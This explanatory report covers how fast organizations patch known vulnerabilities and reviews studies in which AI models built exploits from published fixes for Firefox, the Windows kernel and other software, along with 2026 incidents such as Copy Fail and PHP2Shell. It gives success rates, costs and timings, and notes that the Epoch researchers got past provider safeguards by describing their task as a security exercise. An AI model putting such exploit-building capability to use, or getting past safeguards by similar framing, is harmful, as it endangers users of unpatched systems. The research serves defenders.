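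Patching can also be slow on ordinary computers. Organizations took an average of 137 days to fix a flaw in the file-compression program WinRAR after its CVE record appeared. About 15% of the vulnerable systems still had the flaw a year later.

Tenable, another company that contributed data to Verizon, compares KEV flaws by product category in *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). In nearly all categories, more than half of the affected machines remained unpatched. Software development tools were the worst, followed by virtualization software, which runs several virtual computers on one physical machine. The programs that IT staff use to manage other computers remotely came third, and an attacker who controls one of them may be able to reach every computer it manages.

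These percentages look much worse than the 9% still open in the Qualys data, but Qualys counts every machine equally, so a flaw on ten million laptops adds ten thousand times as much to the total as one on a thousand firewalls. The Qualys total probably consists mostly of flaws in widely used software on employees' computers, which makes it a poor guide to network equipment.

Median patching times for industrial equipment are harder to find, but there are good reasons to expect long delays. Stevens writes in *Why Patching Cadence Should Be a Risk Priority in 2026* that old systems and the need to keep production running can make quick patching temporarily impossible. Factories then have to restrict access to the vulnerable equipment and watch it closely.

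Industrial operators may also have to wait for several companies in turn. In 2014 a flaw called Heartbleed was found in OpenSSL, a free encryption library that many other products contain. According to Murphy and Stone, web server operators could update quickly, but users of industrial control systems had to wait weeks for the manufacturer to rebuild and test its own software. Users whose manufacturer had gone out of business never received a fix.

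### The survival curve

A survival curve shows the share of machines that still lack the patch after *t* days. The term comes from medicine, where the curve shows the share of patients still alive at each point after a diagnosis or treatment. An analyst measures time from the same event for every machine, such as the KEV listing, and counts how many remain unpatched after, for example, one week and four weeks. A machine that never gets the patch stays in the count, whereas the median patching time of patched machines leaves it out.

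Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, explains that Verizon adopted this method to follow each flaw over its whole life. Most measurements of patching count only the flaws closed by the end of the year, even though organizations have had much longer to patch some than others.

The Qualys data give the following curves:

| Days after KEV listing | Still open, 2024 | Still open, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
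| 0 | 80% | 86% |
| 7 | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| 28 | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| 91 | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| 182 | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| 364 | 5.1% | 9.0% |

The curves start below 100% because organizations had already patched some machines before CISA listed the flaw. Results were much better in 2024 than in 2023, but by 2025 they had returned roughly to the 2023 level. Qualys cautions that flaws listed late in a period have a shorter record, so the last rows may look somewhat better than they should.

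The 2025 curve drops below 50% at about day 17, estimated from the points on either side. That is later than the 13-day median, which excludes machines that were never patched.

According to Abbasi, Verizon suggests that the data may reveal a "speed of light" for patching, a limit on how fast people can patch when they have to review and approve each step. The first-week figures give this some support, since organizations closed only around 40% of cases within seven days of detection in each of the four years. But organizations patch employees' computers much faster, which suggests that the limit depends on how they install patches and that they can raise it. Qualys, which sells automation, agrees and recommends using it.

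### What happens when exploits arrive sooner

In 2000, William Arbaugh, William Fithen and John McHugh described the life cycle of a vulnerability and used records of past incidents to show that many break-ins happened after a fix was available. Stefan Frei later divided the period of exposure into the time before disclosure, the time between disclosure and patch, and the time until users install the patch. Murphy and Stone apply the same reasoning to AI qualitatively. They argue that each day of delay becomes riskier as exploits arrive faster, so slow organizations will need to do better than the best ones do today.

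A simple formula puts numbers on this argument. Assume that organizations patch at a constant rate, meaning that they patch the same fraction of the remaining systems every day. If the median is *m* days, the share still unpatched after *t* days is

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*m*)

If organizations patch a constant share of the remaining systems each day and the median patching time is *m* days, half of the systems remain unpatched after *m* days, a quarter after 2*m* days and an eighth after 3*m* days. The daily share is about 1.6% for a median of 43 days and about 21% for a median of 3 days.

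The next table shows the share of systems still unpatched when the exploit arrives. It uses Mandiant's average times-to-exploit for 2018 (63 days) and 2023 (5 days), plus two speeds that AI might make normal (one day and six hours). The 3-day median is an assumption for systems with automatic updates. The other medians roughly match the Qualys figure for employees' computers, the Verizon figure, and the Moody's figure for exploited flaws.

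| Exploit arrives after | *m* = 3 days | *m* = 14 days | *m* = 43 days | *m* = 87 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 days | under 0.1% | 4% | 36% | 61% |
| 5 days | 31% | 78% | 92% | 96% |
| 1 day | 79% | 95% | 98% | 99% |
| 6 hours | 94% | 99% | 99.6% | 99.8% |

If the median patching time is 43 days, patching has protected 64% of systems from an exploit that appears on day 63, but only 8% from one that appears on day 5. Cutting the time to exploit further, to one day, lowers the protected share by another 6 percentage points, to about 2%. Slow patchers had therefore lost most of the protection by 2023, before AI is likely to have had much effect on exploitation.

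Organizations that patch quickly have much more to lose than slow ones if AI shortens the time to exploit. With a median patching time of 3 days, 69% of systems are patched before an exploit that arrives on day 5, but only 21% before one that arrives on day 1 and 6% before one that arrives after six hours. Cutting the time to exploit from five days to one increases exposure most when the median patching time is about 1.7 days, where the share of exposed systems rises from 13% to 67%. An organization that patches half its systems within six hours loses far less, because only about 6% are still unpatched after a day.

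The formula also shows how much faster an organization would have to patch to stay as safe as before. The exposed share depends only on *t* divided by *m*, so the median patching time has to fall in the same proportion as the time-to-exploit. To keep the exposure at 36%, an organization that had a 43-day median when exploits took 63 days would need a median of 3.4 days when exploits take five days, about 16 hours when they take one day, and about 4 hours when they take six hours. Hardly any organization that tests its patches by hand could patch its servers that fast.

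Even older, slower attacks did serious damage. Microsoft had released a patch about two months before the WannaCry attack of 2017, as Murphy and Stone recount, but the attack still hit hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses. By the formula, a median patching time of 43 days would leave 38% of systems unpatched after 60 days.

Attackers break into only part of the exposed share. On the day of the first attack there may be only one victim, and the attacker needs time to reach others. Qualys finds that, for 88% of the 52 flaws it studied, organizations took longer on average to patch than attackers took to launch the first known attack. This comparison makes the defenders' position look worse than it was, because many organizations patched in time to avoid later attacks. Qualys acknowledges that the 52 flaws may also be unusually serious.

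In another respect the formula is too favourable to defenders, because it assumes that patching starts on the day of release. The invented company above did not detect its flaw until ten days later, so all ten of its servers would still have been unpatched if an exploit had appeared on day 5. If patching starts after ten days and the median time from then on is 43 days, 43% of systems are still open to an exploit on day 63, instead of 36%.

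### Machines that never get the patch

The constant rate fits the Qualys data well for the first month, when the number of unpatched machines in 2025 was falling fast enough to halve every 21 or 22 days. Patching then slowed sharply, leaving what statisticians call a long tail. The halving time rose to about 82 days between day 28 and day 91, and to about 317 days in the second half of the year.

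Part of the tail of unpatched flaws is on machines that nobody intends to patch or that nobody remembers. Qualys mentions unclear ownership, old equipment, and systems too important to interrupt. The tail for 2025 contained roughly 47 million cases, each being one flaw on one machine.

The formula can include these machines. If a share *p* never gets the patch and the rest follow the constant rate, then

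*S*(*t*) = *p* + (1 − *p*) · 2^(−*t*/*m*)

If *p* is 9%, the share still open after a year in the Qualys data, and *m* is 3 days for the other machines, then 9% of machines are still unpatched when an exploit appears on day 63, where the simple formula gave almost none. For an exploit on day 5, the share is 38% instead of 31%, and for one on day 1 it is 81% instead of 79%. The tail therefore makes the most difference for slow exploits, because quick patching would otherwise give almost complete protection against them.

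The effect of AI also depends on whether attackers strike immediately or keep trying for months. If the exploit arrives on day 1 instead of day 5, the share of machines open to it at that moment more than doubles, from 38% to 81%. But most of these machines get the patch within days, so over the whole year the average machine is open to the exploit for about 36 days instead of 34, an increase of only 7%. Machines that never get the patch account for nearly all of this exposure time. The faster exploit would therefore greatly help a worm, which spreads by itself within hours, but would help a criminal who scans for forgotten servers all year very little.

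Qualys measures exposure similarly, by multiplying the number of vulnerable machines by the days they stay vulnerable. Its example is Follina, a 2022 flaw in a Windows support tool that attackers could trigger with a Word document. The average organization had about 400 vulnerable machines and accumulated about 33,000 machine-days of exposure. About 36% of that came in the 30 days before disclosure, when patching could not have helped. Only 19% came in the first 23 days after disclosure, when organizations were patching most actively, and 44% came later. That later period made up 70% of the exposure after disclosure.

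The tail may be far larger if we count organizations that have not finished patching rather than individual unpatched machines. In Verizon's data, organizations had not fully patched 74% of their KEV flaws. If we make the extreme assumption that they never will, and use a 43-day median for the rest, 83% of the cases are still open on day 63 and 98% on day 5. The fall in time-to-exploit between 2018 and 2023 would then have reduced protection by 15 percentage points rather than 56. This must overstate the tail, since organizations will have finished some of those cases after the data ended.

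Even a small share of unpatched systems can leave attackers with many targets. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found 3% of the encrypted sites among the web's million most popular were still vulnerable to Heartbleed almost two months after its disclosure. Those sites would have been exposed even if an exploit had taken two months to write.

For machines like these, AI matters mainly if it brings more attackers or helps them find more targets. Murphy and Stone expect it to do both. They note that tools can already scan nearly all of the older internet address system in a few minutes, and they expect AI to make it easier to identify systems running vulnerable versions.

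## Testing how fast AI turns a patch into an exploit

The two shortest times in the exposure table above, one day and six hours, were assumptions about how fast AI can turn a patch into an exploit. Since June 2026, several research groups have published tests that show how realistic those assumptions are. The best models took from just under an hour to two days to build working exploits from published fixes, but in most of the tests they failed on more than half of the flaws. All the tests were run in laboratories, and most stopped well short of a real attack.

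### Before and after language models

Researchers tried to automate this work long before language models. In 2008 David Brumley, Pongsin Poosankam, Dawn Song and Jiang Zheng presented *Automatic patch-based exploit generation is possible* at a security conference. Wijayadi and colleagues, including Song, cite it for the point that a patch can guide an attacker to a working exploit. Other tools have used symbolic execution, which works out mathematically which inputs reach a given piece of code, or fuzzing, which tries huge numbers of inputs until the program breaks. Tran, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) write in *Pocevolve* that these methods struggle with complex program behaviour.

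Early language models were also poor at this. CyberGym is a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, made from real flaws. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, succeeded on 3.5% of the tasks when given the least information about each flaw and 17.1% when given the most. Newer models have done better. In August 2026, the benchmark's public ranking listed GLM-5.1 at 68.7%, compared with 9.4% for GPT-4.1 at the same level of information, though the Chinese company Z.ai submitted the GLM-5.1 score for its own model and used different software to run it.

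Tran and colleagues tested an old and a new model on the same 190 flaws, which makes the comparison cleaner. With plain instructions, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, produced a proof of concept for 19.5% of the flaws, while the recent Qwen3.7-Plus did so for 77.9%. PoCGen, a specialized tool that combines a language model with program analysis, raised the older model's rate to 48.4% but lowered the newer model's to 64.2%. Success rates from 2024 and 2025 are therefore a poor guide to what models can do now.

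### Crashes and working exploits

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the most detailed test of speed, *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026). The test used 18 security fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from web pages. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, had shipped the fixes in versions 148 and 149, in February and March 2026. For each fix, the model received the changed code, the name of the component, Mozilla's severity rating, and a copy of the engine from before and after the fix. It could run commands and edit files, but it had no internet access and did not see Mozilla's advisory or the demonstration from whoever had reported the flaw.

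Six Claude models each had three attempts per flaw to produce a proof of concept, defined as an input that crashed the old engine but not the repaired one. Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, succeeded on 14 of the 18 flaws, Opus 4.8 on 11, and the older Opus 4.5 on 2. Mythos Preview produced its first proof of concept in about 12 minutes and had 13 within 40 minutes, but the 14th took roughly three hours.

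The model's code counted as an exploit if it read a secret from a file that JavaScript should not be able to reach and, again, worked only on the old engine. Mythos Preview built exploits for eight flaws, finishing the first in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Opus 4.8 built two exploits, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one each, and the other two models built none. In the 2017 study by Ablon and Bogart, skilled people took about three weeks on average to build an exploit.

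Xiao and colleagues calculated these times in a way that favours the model. They added the fastest of three attempts at the crash to the fastest of three attempts at the exploit. They also timed each flaw separately, so the 12 hours seem to be the time for the slowest of the eight, with work on all of them running in parallel. Working through the flaws one at a time would have taken longer.

The same team then tested 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft does not publish the source code, so the model had to work from compiled programs, which computers run but people cannot easily read. It received the old and new versions, a machine-made reconstruction of the old code, a list of the functions that had changed, and Microsoft's public advisory. The reported times exclude the total of about two hours spent preparing the reconstructions and comparisons. The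 flaws dated from January and February 2026, later than the training data of every model in the test, so that data could not have included a published solution.

Mythos Preview crashed the system through 18 of the 21 flaws. The first crash took 31 minutes and all 18 took less than six hours, at a total cost of about $2,200. Opus 4.8 managed 15, and Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 managed 13 each. For eight flaws, Mythos Preview then built an exploit that gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine. The eight exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. No other model built one, although Opus 4.8 came close in several attempts.

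Anthropic turned off the safeguards on its public models for these tests, so the results for Opus and Sonnet show what those models can do. A customer who asked for the same help could have been refused.

Microsoft's ratings poorly predicted which flaws the model could trigger. The company had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, yet Mythos Preview produced a crash for 13 of those 14 and a full exploit for one rated unlikely. Xiao and colleagues suggest that Microsoft based its ratings on what human researchers can do and may need to change them.

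The paper concludes that one person can now turn a month's patches into working exploits in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars and without special expertise. This goes further than its results. The eight Firefox exploits took about 12 hours, the eight Windows exploits cost $15,700, and the model failed to exploit 10 of the 18 Firefox flaws and 13 of the 21 Windows flaws. The claim about expertise is also hard to judge from this test, since specialists built the test environment and prepared the material.

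### Why an exploit can be ready before the patch

When Mozilla's programmers fix a flaw in Firefox, they add the new code to a public repository, where it waits for a scheduled release. In Anthropic's set, the median wait was 19 days. Anyone can study the fix from the day it appears, but ordinary users can't install it until the release.

The fix that Mythos Preview turned into an exploit fastest became public 18 days before Mozilla released Firefox 148 on 24 February. Someone who gave the model the fix on the day it became public would have had a working exploit for the JavaScript engine within an hour. Even Firefox users who installed every update immediately would have been running the vulnerable version until the release.

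Xiao and colleagues reconstructed what could have happened, timing the model only on fixes that had already been public for at least 90 days. They also told the model which change to look at, whereas an attacker in February would first have had to find that change among everything else Mozilla's programmers had added.

An attack during those 18 days would have a negative time-to-exploit. In Mandiant's average, it would look the same as an attack by someone who had found the flaw independently, even though the attacker had learned of it from the vendor's fix. Only the vendor could prevent such an attack, by publishing the fix later or releasing the patch sooner. Mozilla has since moved its smaller Firefox updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule.

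Microsoft posts its patched programs and its advisories on the same day, so attackers don't get this head start. They can still develop an exploit before many machines install the patch. Xiao and colleagues use Windows Autopatch, a service that manages updates for organizations, as an example of fairly fast patching. It typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of enrolled machines, and it does not force a restart until day 11.

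Many open-source projects publish fixes early, as Mozilla does. Tran and colleagues examined 26,803 CVE records that link to a fix on GitHub. In 97.1% of cases the fix was public before the record appeared, by a median of 18 days and a mean of 147. The match with the 18 days for Firefox is a coincidence, since that period ends with a browser release and this one with a CVE record. The records studied are only about 7% of all CVE records, and the figures describe open-source software, not products like Windows. For open-source software, time-to-exploit measured from the CVE record starts well after an attacker could have begun work.

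During this period there is usually no public description of the flaw. Tran and colleagues tested whether a model can write an exploit without one. They gave it only the fix and the surrounding code for each of the 190 flaws, all in JavaScript packages. Their system, PoCEvolve, has the model infer what the fix repairs, write a proof of concept, run it, and revise its own instructions after failures. It succeeded on 58.4% of the flaws with GPT-4o-mini and on up to 85.3% with Qwen3.7-Plus. The average cost never exceeded about 25 cents per flaw.

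These rates are high partly because the task is easier than Anthropic's. The system only has to demonstrate a flaw, and all the flaws belong to five common types. Some are also old, including one example from 2018 that a model may have seen discussed during training. Tran and colleagues built the system for defenders, who could use a proof of concept to check whether they are affected and whether the patch works.

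### Attacking the whole browser

Anthropic tested the JavaScript engine in isolation, but a complete browser has further protections between a web page and the user's files. The non-profit research organization Epoch AI tested the complete browser with GLM 5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places it first among open-weight models.

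The model's task was to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker as soon as the page opened. *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the model had the Firefox version, a few simple tools, and all public information available up to the day of that version's release. The researchers told it to look for fixes that were not yet in the released browser and gave no further help. Mozilla describes security fixes in its public code as ordinary improvements, so the model, unlike Mythos Preview, had to recognize them itself.

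Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM 5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October. They allowed up to 48 hours for each version, and the fastest attempt took 12. Each version was current for just under a week on average, so an attacker who started on the day of a release and needed the full 48 hours would have had more than four days left before the next one.

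Attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox, however, relied on both the unreleased fixes and a separate, unpublished flaw, which the model used to get past the browser's remaining protections. A Russian news report, *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), says the model rediscovered this flaw in every case. After Epoch reported the flaw, Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159, released on 27 October.

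The test therefore measures both N-day and zero-day work, and it is unclear how the model would do against Firefox 159, where it would need another way past the same protections. The six successes are also not independent, because the extra flaw contributed to several or all of them. If they were independent, a method that worked on fewer than about 61% of releases would have less than about a 5% chance of succeeding all six times (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). The shared flaw makes the evidence weaker than that.

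Each of the six successful attacks cost about $1,000 in computing. Epoch spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work in total, including preliminary tests and building a realistic environment without internet access. A real attacker would not need to do all of this extra work, but someone starting from nothing would probably spend well over $1,000 on the first success.

Ament and colleagues described the task to the model as a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards interrupted them. They say nothing else they did would have distinguished them from a real attacker.

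They also spent around $100,000 on similar attacks against Google's Chrome browser, and none of those worked. They warn that better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. Another test suggests that AI can exploit Chrome when the flaws are already known. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Anthropic gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of the model, public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and one other known flaw. The model combined them into an exploit in eight hours for $20.40, with 20 minutes of a researcher's time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and was arguing that the release of GLM-5.3 was dangerous, but Epoch does not have that interest, and its Firefox result supports the same conclusion.

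### How much the patch helps

The Firefox and Windows tests always give the model a fix, so they don't measure how much its success depends on having one. CyberBinGym, a benchmark by Wijayadi and colleagues at universities in Singapore and California, tests this directly. It has 100 tasks based on real flaws in 53 open-source projects, including programs for processing images, compressing files and encrypting data. The model receives compiled versions of a program from before and after a fix, but no source code or description of the flaw. The comparison is often noisy because the median update changed about 1,000 lines of source code across about 30 files.

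They tested three agents, which are models connected to tools so that they can carry out many steps on their own. The providers had turned off safeguards for the main tests under programmes for trusted researchers. The agents triggered the repaired flaw in most tasks but seldom managed to take secret data from a running copy of the program:

| Agent and model | Triggered the flaw | Built an exploit | Average time per task | Average cost per task |
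|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 88% | 20% | 2.1 hours | $28.11 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 85% | 6% | 1.3 hours | $14.90 |
| Kimi Code with Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 64% | 0% | 5.8 hours | $38.34 |

The average costs per task include failed attempts. Dividing the total cost by the number of exploits gives about $141 per exploit for Codex and about $248 for Claude Code, even though Claude Code was cheaper per task. Both figures are far below Anthropic's $2,000 per Windows exploit, but most of the tested programs are much smaller than Windows, and the tests left out some common protections.

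To isolate the effect of the patch, Wijayadi and colleagues ran Codex on 20 of the tasks with and without the repaired program. Having the repaired program raised the share of tasks in which Codex triggered the flaw from 55% to 90%, and the share in which it built an exploit from 10% to 25%. The average cost fell from $36.59 to $31.42. The sample is small, and the exploit rates represent only two and five tasks, but the difference supports the old argument that a patch gives attackers useful information.

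Written descriptions of the flaws helped less. With them, Kimi Code did slightly better on 50 tasks and built its only exploit. Codex did slightly worse, but only by two tasks, which may be chance. If the result holds, keeping an advisory vague would do little to slow a strong agent that already has the patch.

Wijayadi and colleagues also read the records of all 26 successful exploits, 20 by Codex and 6 by Claude Code. In 17 of them, differences between the two versions pointed to the flaw the agent used. In seven more, the patch influenced the search but did not identify that flaw. In four of these seven, Codex judged the repaired flaw too weak to be useful and looked for a better one in the old version. As in the Firefox test, a published fix may prompt a search that finds a different flaw from the one it repaired.

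Results also depended on how much computation the agent could use. On the same 20 tasks, Codex without extended reasoning triggered six flaws and exploited none, and it cost $2.33 per task. At the maximum reasoning setting, it triggered 18 and exploited five, and it cost $31.42 per task. A cheap test that finds no exploits is therefore weak evidence that a model can't build them.

### How often a repeated attempt succeeds

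Most published success rates count a flaw as solved if any of several attempts worked. Xiao and colleagues tested how repeatable their Firefox crashes were by running each of three models 50 times on each of the 18 flaws. Mythos Preview succeeded in all 50 attempts for seven flaws. Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so for one flaw.

Full exploits seem much harder to repeat. Wijayadi and colleagues ran Codex three times on each of 20 tasks. On average, a single run produced an exploit for 11.7% of tasks, at least one of two runs did for 20%, and at least one of three did for 25%. These averages imply that Codex exploited two tasks in two of their three runs, three tasks in one run each, and no task in all three. After a successful run, another run on the same task therefore succeeded only about 2 times in 7.

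An attacker can reuse an exploit that worked once, so low reliability mainly means paying for more attempts. It matters more for interpreting another result. Wijayadi and colleagues rebuilt the 20 programs that Codex had exploited in the main test, adding standard protections that make memory errors harder to use, and Codex succeeded on only two. Its low reliability suggests that much of this drop came from chance. If Codex repeats a success only 2 times in 7, a second run would have succeeded on about six of the 20 even with the programs unchanged. That estimate is rough because it rests on seven successful runs. Wijayadi and colleagues also caution that the result does not isolate the effect of the protections.

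### From a working exploit to an attack

None of these tests required the model to find organizations that run the vulnerable version or to avoid detection by their security staff. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge both gaps and add that delivering the exploit also takes time and resources. But like Murphy and Stone, they argue that writing the exploit has been the main obstacle.

The tests also leave out different parts of a real attack. Anthropic's Firefox exploits would still have to get past the rest of the browser's protections, and the Windows exploits work only for someone who already has an account on the machine. Epoch's attack covers more, since it defeats the whole browser and gets the file out, but the attacker must still get people to visit the web page. In CyberBinGym, the target is a test service that the agent can already reach. PoCEvolve leaves out almost all of the attack,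 because it ends with a demonstration of the flaw.

Adapting a finished exploit to a particular target can also take hours. A researcher at the security company Hacktron gave five models a working exploit for a flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and asked them to make it work against a realistic copy of a wiki site. Hacktron's *php2shell* reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 took 3 hours and 28 minutes and GPT-5.6 Sol took 6 hours and 10 minutes. GLM 5.3 had not succeeded after more than 20 hours, and two other open-weight models did not get past the first stage. This was one small test by a company that sells security services.

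If every target needs hours of further work, attacks will spread more slowly than the time to the first exploit suggests. This may be one reason Lbath and colleagues have seen no noticeable change so far in the time from disclosure to attack.

### Times, success rates and costs

The times in the next table are not directly comparable because Anthropic's are the fastest of three attempts for each flaw, while CyberBinGym's are averages over all tasks, including failures. The costs cover only computing, not staff or preparation.

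| Study and model | Result the model had to produce | Success | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, Mythos Preview | crash of Firefox's JavaScript engine | 14 of 18 flaws | 12 minutes to about 3 hours | – |
| Xiao and colleagues, Mythos Preview | exploit for Firefox's JavaScript engine | 8 of 18 flaws | just under 1 hour to about 12 hours | – |
| Xiao and colleagues, Mythos Preview | crash of the Windows kernel | 18 of 21 flaws | 31 minutes to under 6 hours | about $2,200 in total |
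| Xiao and colleagues, Mythos Preview | full control of a Windows machine | 8 of 21 flaws | hours | about $2,000 per exploit |
| Ament and colleagues, GLM 5.3 | theft of a file through the whole Firefox browser | 6 of 6 releases | 12 to 48 hours | about $1,000 per release |
| Ament and colleagues, GLM 5.3 | a similar attack through Chrome | none | – | about $100,000 in total |
| Wijayadi and colleagues, Codex with GPT-5.6 | exploit for a compiled program | 20 of 100 tasks | 2.1 hours per task | about $141 per exploit |
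| Wijayadi and colleagues, Claude Code with Opus 5 | exploit for a compiled program | 6 of 100 tasks | 1.3 hours per task | about $248 per exploit |
| Tran and colleagues, Qwen3.7-Plus | proof of concept for a JavaScript package | up to 85.3% of 190 flaws | – | at most about $0.25 per flaw |

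## Checking the experiments against recorded attacks

If attackers were using AI as well as the researchers in these tests did, recent attacks should show signs of it. So far the evidence is mixed. AI tools helped researchers find at least two of three widely reported flaws of 2026, and attackers tried to exploit all three within days of disclosure or earlier. But no public evidence shows that AI wrote the exploits used in successful attacks on these flaws, and overall time-to-exploit figures have stayed flat.

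### Copy Fail: found with AI, attacked with a public exploit

On 23 March 2026, Taeyang Lee of the security company Theori reported a flaw in the kernel of Linux, an operating system that runs many of the world's servers. The flaw let anyone with an ordinary account on a vulnerable machine take full control of it. According to Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)*, developers added a fix to the main version of the kernel on 1 April, the flaw received its CVE identifier on 22 April, and the details became public on 29 April.

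Borecraft (2026), a small independent site, reports that CISA added Copy Fail to its KEV catalogue on 1 May, citing evidence of active exploitation. Microsoft had seen only preliminary testing by then but expected more. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that Iranian attackers were using the flaw within days to hijack servers and flood other systems with traffic from them.

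If we take the KEV listing as the first attack, the time-to-exploit is 30 days from the fix, 9 days from the CVE identifier or 2 days from public disclosure. These figures don't account for the delay many Linux users faced in getting the fix. Most organizations get their kernel from a distribution, a packaged version of Linux such as Ubuntu or Debian, and some major distributions had not yet shipped the fix when Tenable wrote, so their users had no patch to install even though an exploit was public.

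AI's part in the discovery is fairly clear. Theori credits its AI tool, Xint Code, with finding the flaw in about an hour of scanning. That hour doesn't include Lee's work before or after the scan. Tenable credits the discovery "in part" to the tool, and *A New Paradigm for Vulnerability Analysis in Human-AI Collaboration*, by the security company Antiy, also describes it as joint work by researchers and an AI platform.

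There is no similar evidence about the attacks. A reliable exploit of only 732 bytes was already public, so attackers could copy it and had little need for an AI model.

### Dirty Frag: an embargo on a flaw with a public fix

Hyunwoo Kim, a vulnerability researcher, privately reported two similar flaws to the kernel's maintainers on 29 and 30 April, just as Copy Fail became public. According to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026), Kim also sent patches to the Linux networking mailing list. On 7 May Kim sent the details and an exploit to a private list for Linux distributions, under an embargo that was to last until 12 May.

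The embargo failed within hours, when someone outside the group published details and an exploit for one of the flaws. Kim then released everything with the distributions' agreement. The Decoder reports that no distribution had a patch ready and that Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

At first nobody knew how the outsider had learned of the flaw. LWN, a news site about Linux, suggested that the outsider might have found it independently, and The Decoder later reported this as fact. But SiCk (2026), a developer who had published one of the exploits, says in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* that the exploit came from reading a fix that a maintainer had already added to the public code. "Anyone can read code commits," SiCk told Open Source For You, in *Public Linux Code Commits Trigger Early Dirty Frag Disclosure*. The security researcher Brad Spengler had publicly compared the flaw behind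 that fix to Copy Fail. SiCk recognized the problem, built a proof of concept and published it on 7 May without knowing of the embargo.

SiCk had a reason to deny breaking a confidence, but others can check when the fix became public. If this account is right, the embargo covered Kim's explanation of the flaw but not the fix that revealed it. A shorter embargo would not have helped, because the fix was public before the embargo began. Firefox users were exposed in the same way while fixes waited in public code for the next release.

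SiCk does not mention using AI, and an experienced person could have done this work by reading the code. The published accounts credit Kim with the discovery but do not establish whether an AI tool helped. AI did influence the work indirectly, because Copy Fail, a flaw found with AI, had shown people what to look for.

### PHP2Shell: millions of attempts and few break-ins

PHP, the programming language in Hacktron's test, runs on around 70% of websites whose server language is known. *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, had known of an underlying problem since 2024 but had found no way to exploit or fix it. At the foundation's request, the security company Calif began examining PHP with OpenAI's tools on 30 July 2026. On 11 August, a Calif researcher found a way to exploit the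 problem, and OpenAI's researchers did so later that day.

The security company Wiz found it in a different way. UA.News' *AI found a longstanding PHP vulnerability; patch released early*, citing a report in TIME, describes how a Wiz researcher asked an AI agent to check whether a weakness in one website program also affected another. Eight hours later, the agent reported that the second program was not affected, but that it had found a problem in PHP itself. The researcher first thought this was a mistake. Wiz's staff then spent several days working out what the agent had found. According to Xataka's *Los fallos críticos de PHP acaban de hacerse públicos*, Wiz reported its findings to the PHP team on 24 August, 13 days after Calif.

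About 15 people from the companies involved worked on the fix for several weeks, and the developers planned to release it in late October. The next table shows how the secret came out. Most of its times come from the PHP Foundation's review, relayed in Fastly's *PHP2Shell*, and Amazon's account, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*. Fastly protects websites from attack, and Amazon runs decoy servers that record what attackers try.

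| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | someone tries to exploit the flaws on an Amazon decoy |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | the CVE identifiers begin to circulate online, without technical details |
| 20 October, 19:30 | the PHP team announces the coming patch and brings its release forward by a day |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its exploit by mistake, then deletes it |
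| 20 October, about 23:00 | confidential advice on protecting servers may have leaked |
| 21 October, about 02:00 | Amazon's decoys record the first of a new series of attempts |
| 21 October, 03:59 | Fastly sees the first tool named after the flaws |
| 21 October, 07:41 | the software company Chainguard publishes programs that contain the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 | the PHP team releases the patches |

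Attempts multiplied after the release. The head of the internet company Cloudflare, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes, and eventually millions. These counts are a poor measure of attackers because they can include checks by defenders. Fastly stored about 250,000 requests from tools named after the flaws, and about a third of those requests carried labels identifying them as defensive checks.

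Far fewer attacks succeeded. According to ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update*, the security company Sophos reported a break-in at a customer but withdrew the report on 22 October after finding only scans and failed attempts. Three weeks after the patch, a consultant quoted in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* knew of only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mainly on Palo Alto firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet, though more break-ins may still be discovered.

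One reason is that the exploit depends on how each server arranges its memory, which an attacker cannot easily find out remotely. Hacktron's test is consistent with this, since even the fastest model took hours to adapt a working exploit. But the obstacle can be overcome, as VulnCheck built an exploit that works on several versions of PHP with a common memory protection switched on.

The time-to-exploit is minus 4 days if we count the attempt on 17 October. But DonanımHaber's *PHP açıklarına yönelik saldırıların günler önce başladığı ortaya çıktı* notes that Amazon had not established whether the attempts on its decoys would have worked on real servers. A series that counts only successful break-ins would give a later date, perhaps after the patch. As attempts become easier to make, the choice between counting attempts and counting successful break-ins will matter more.

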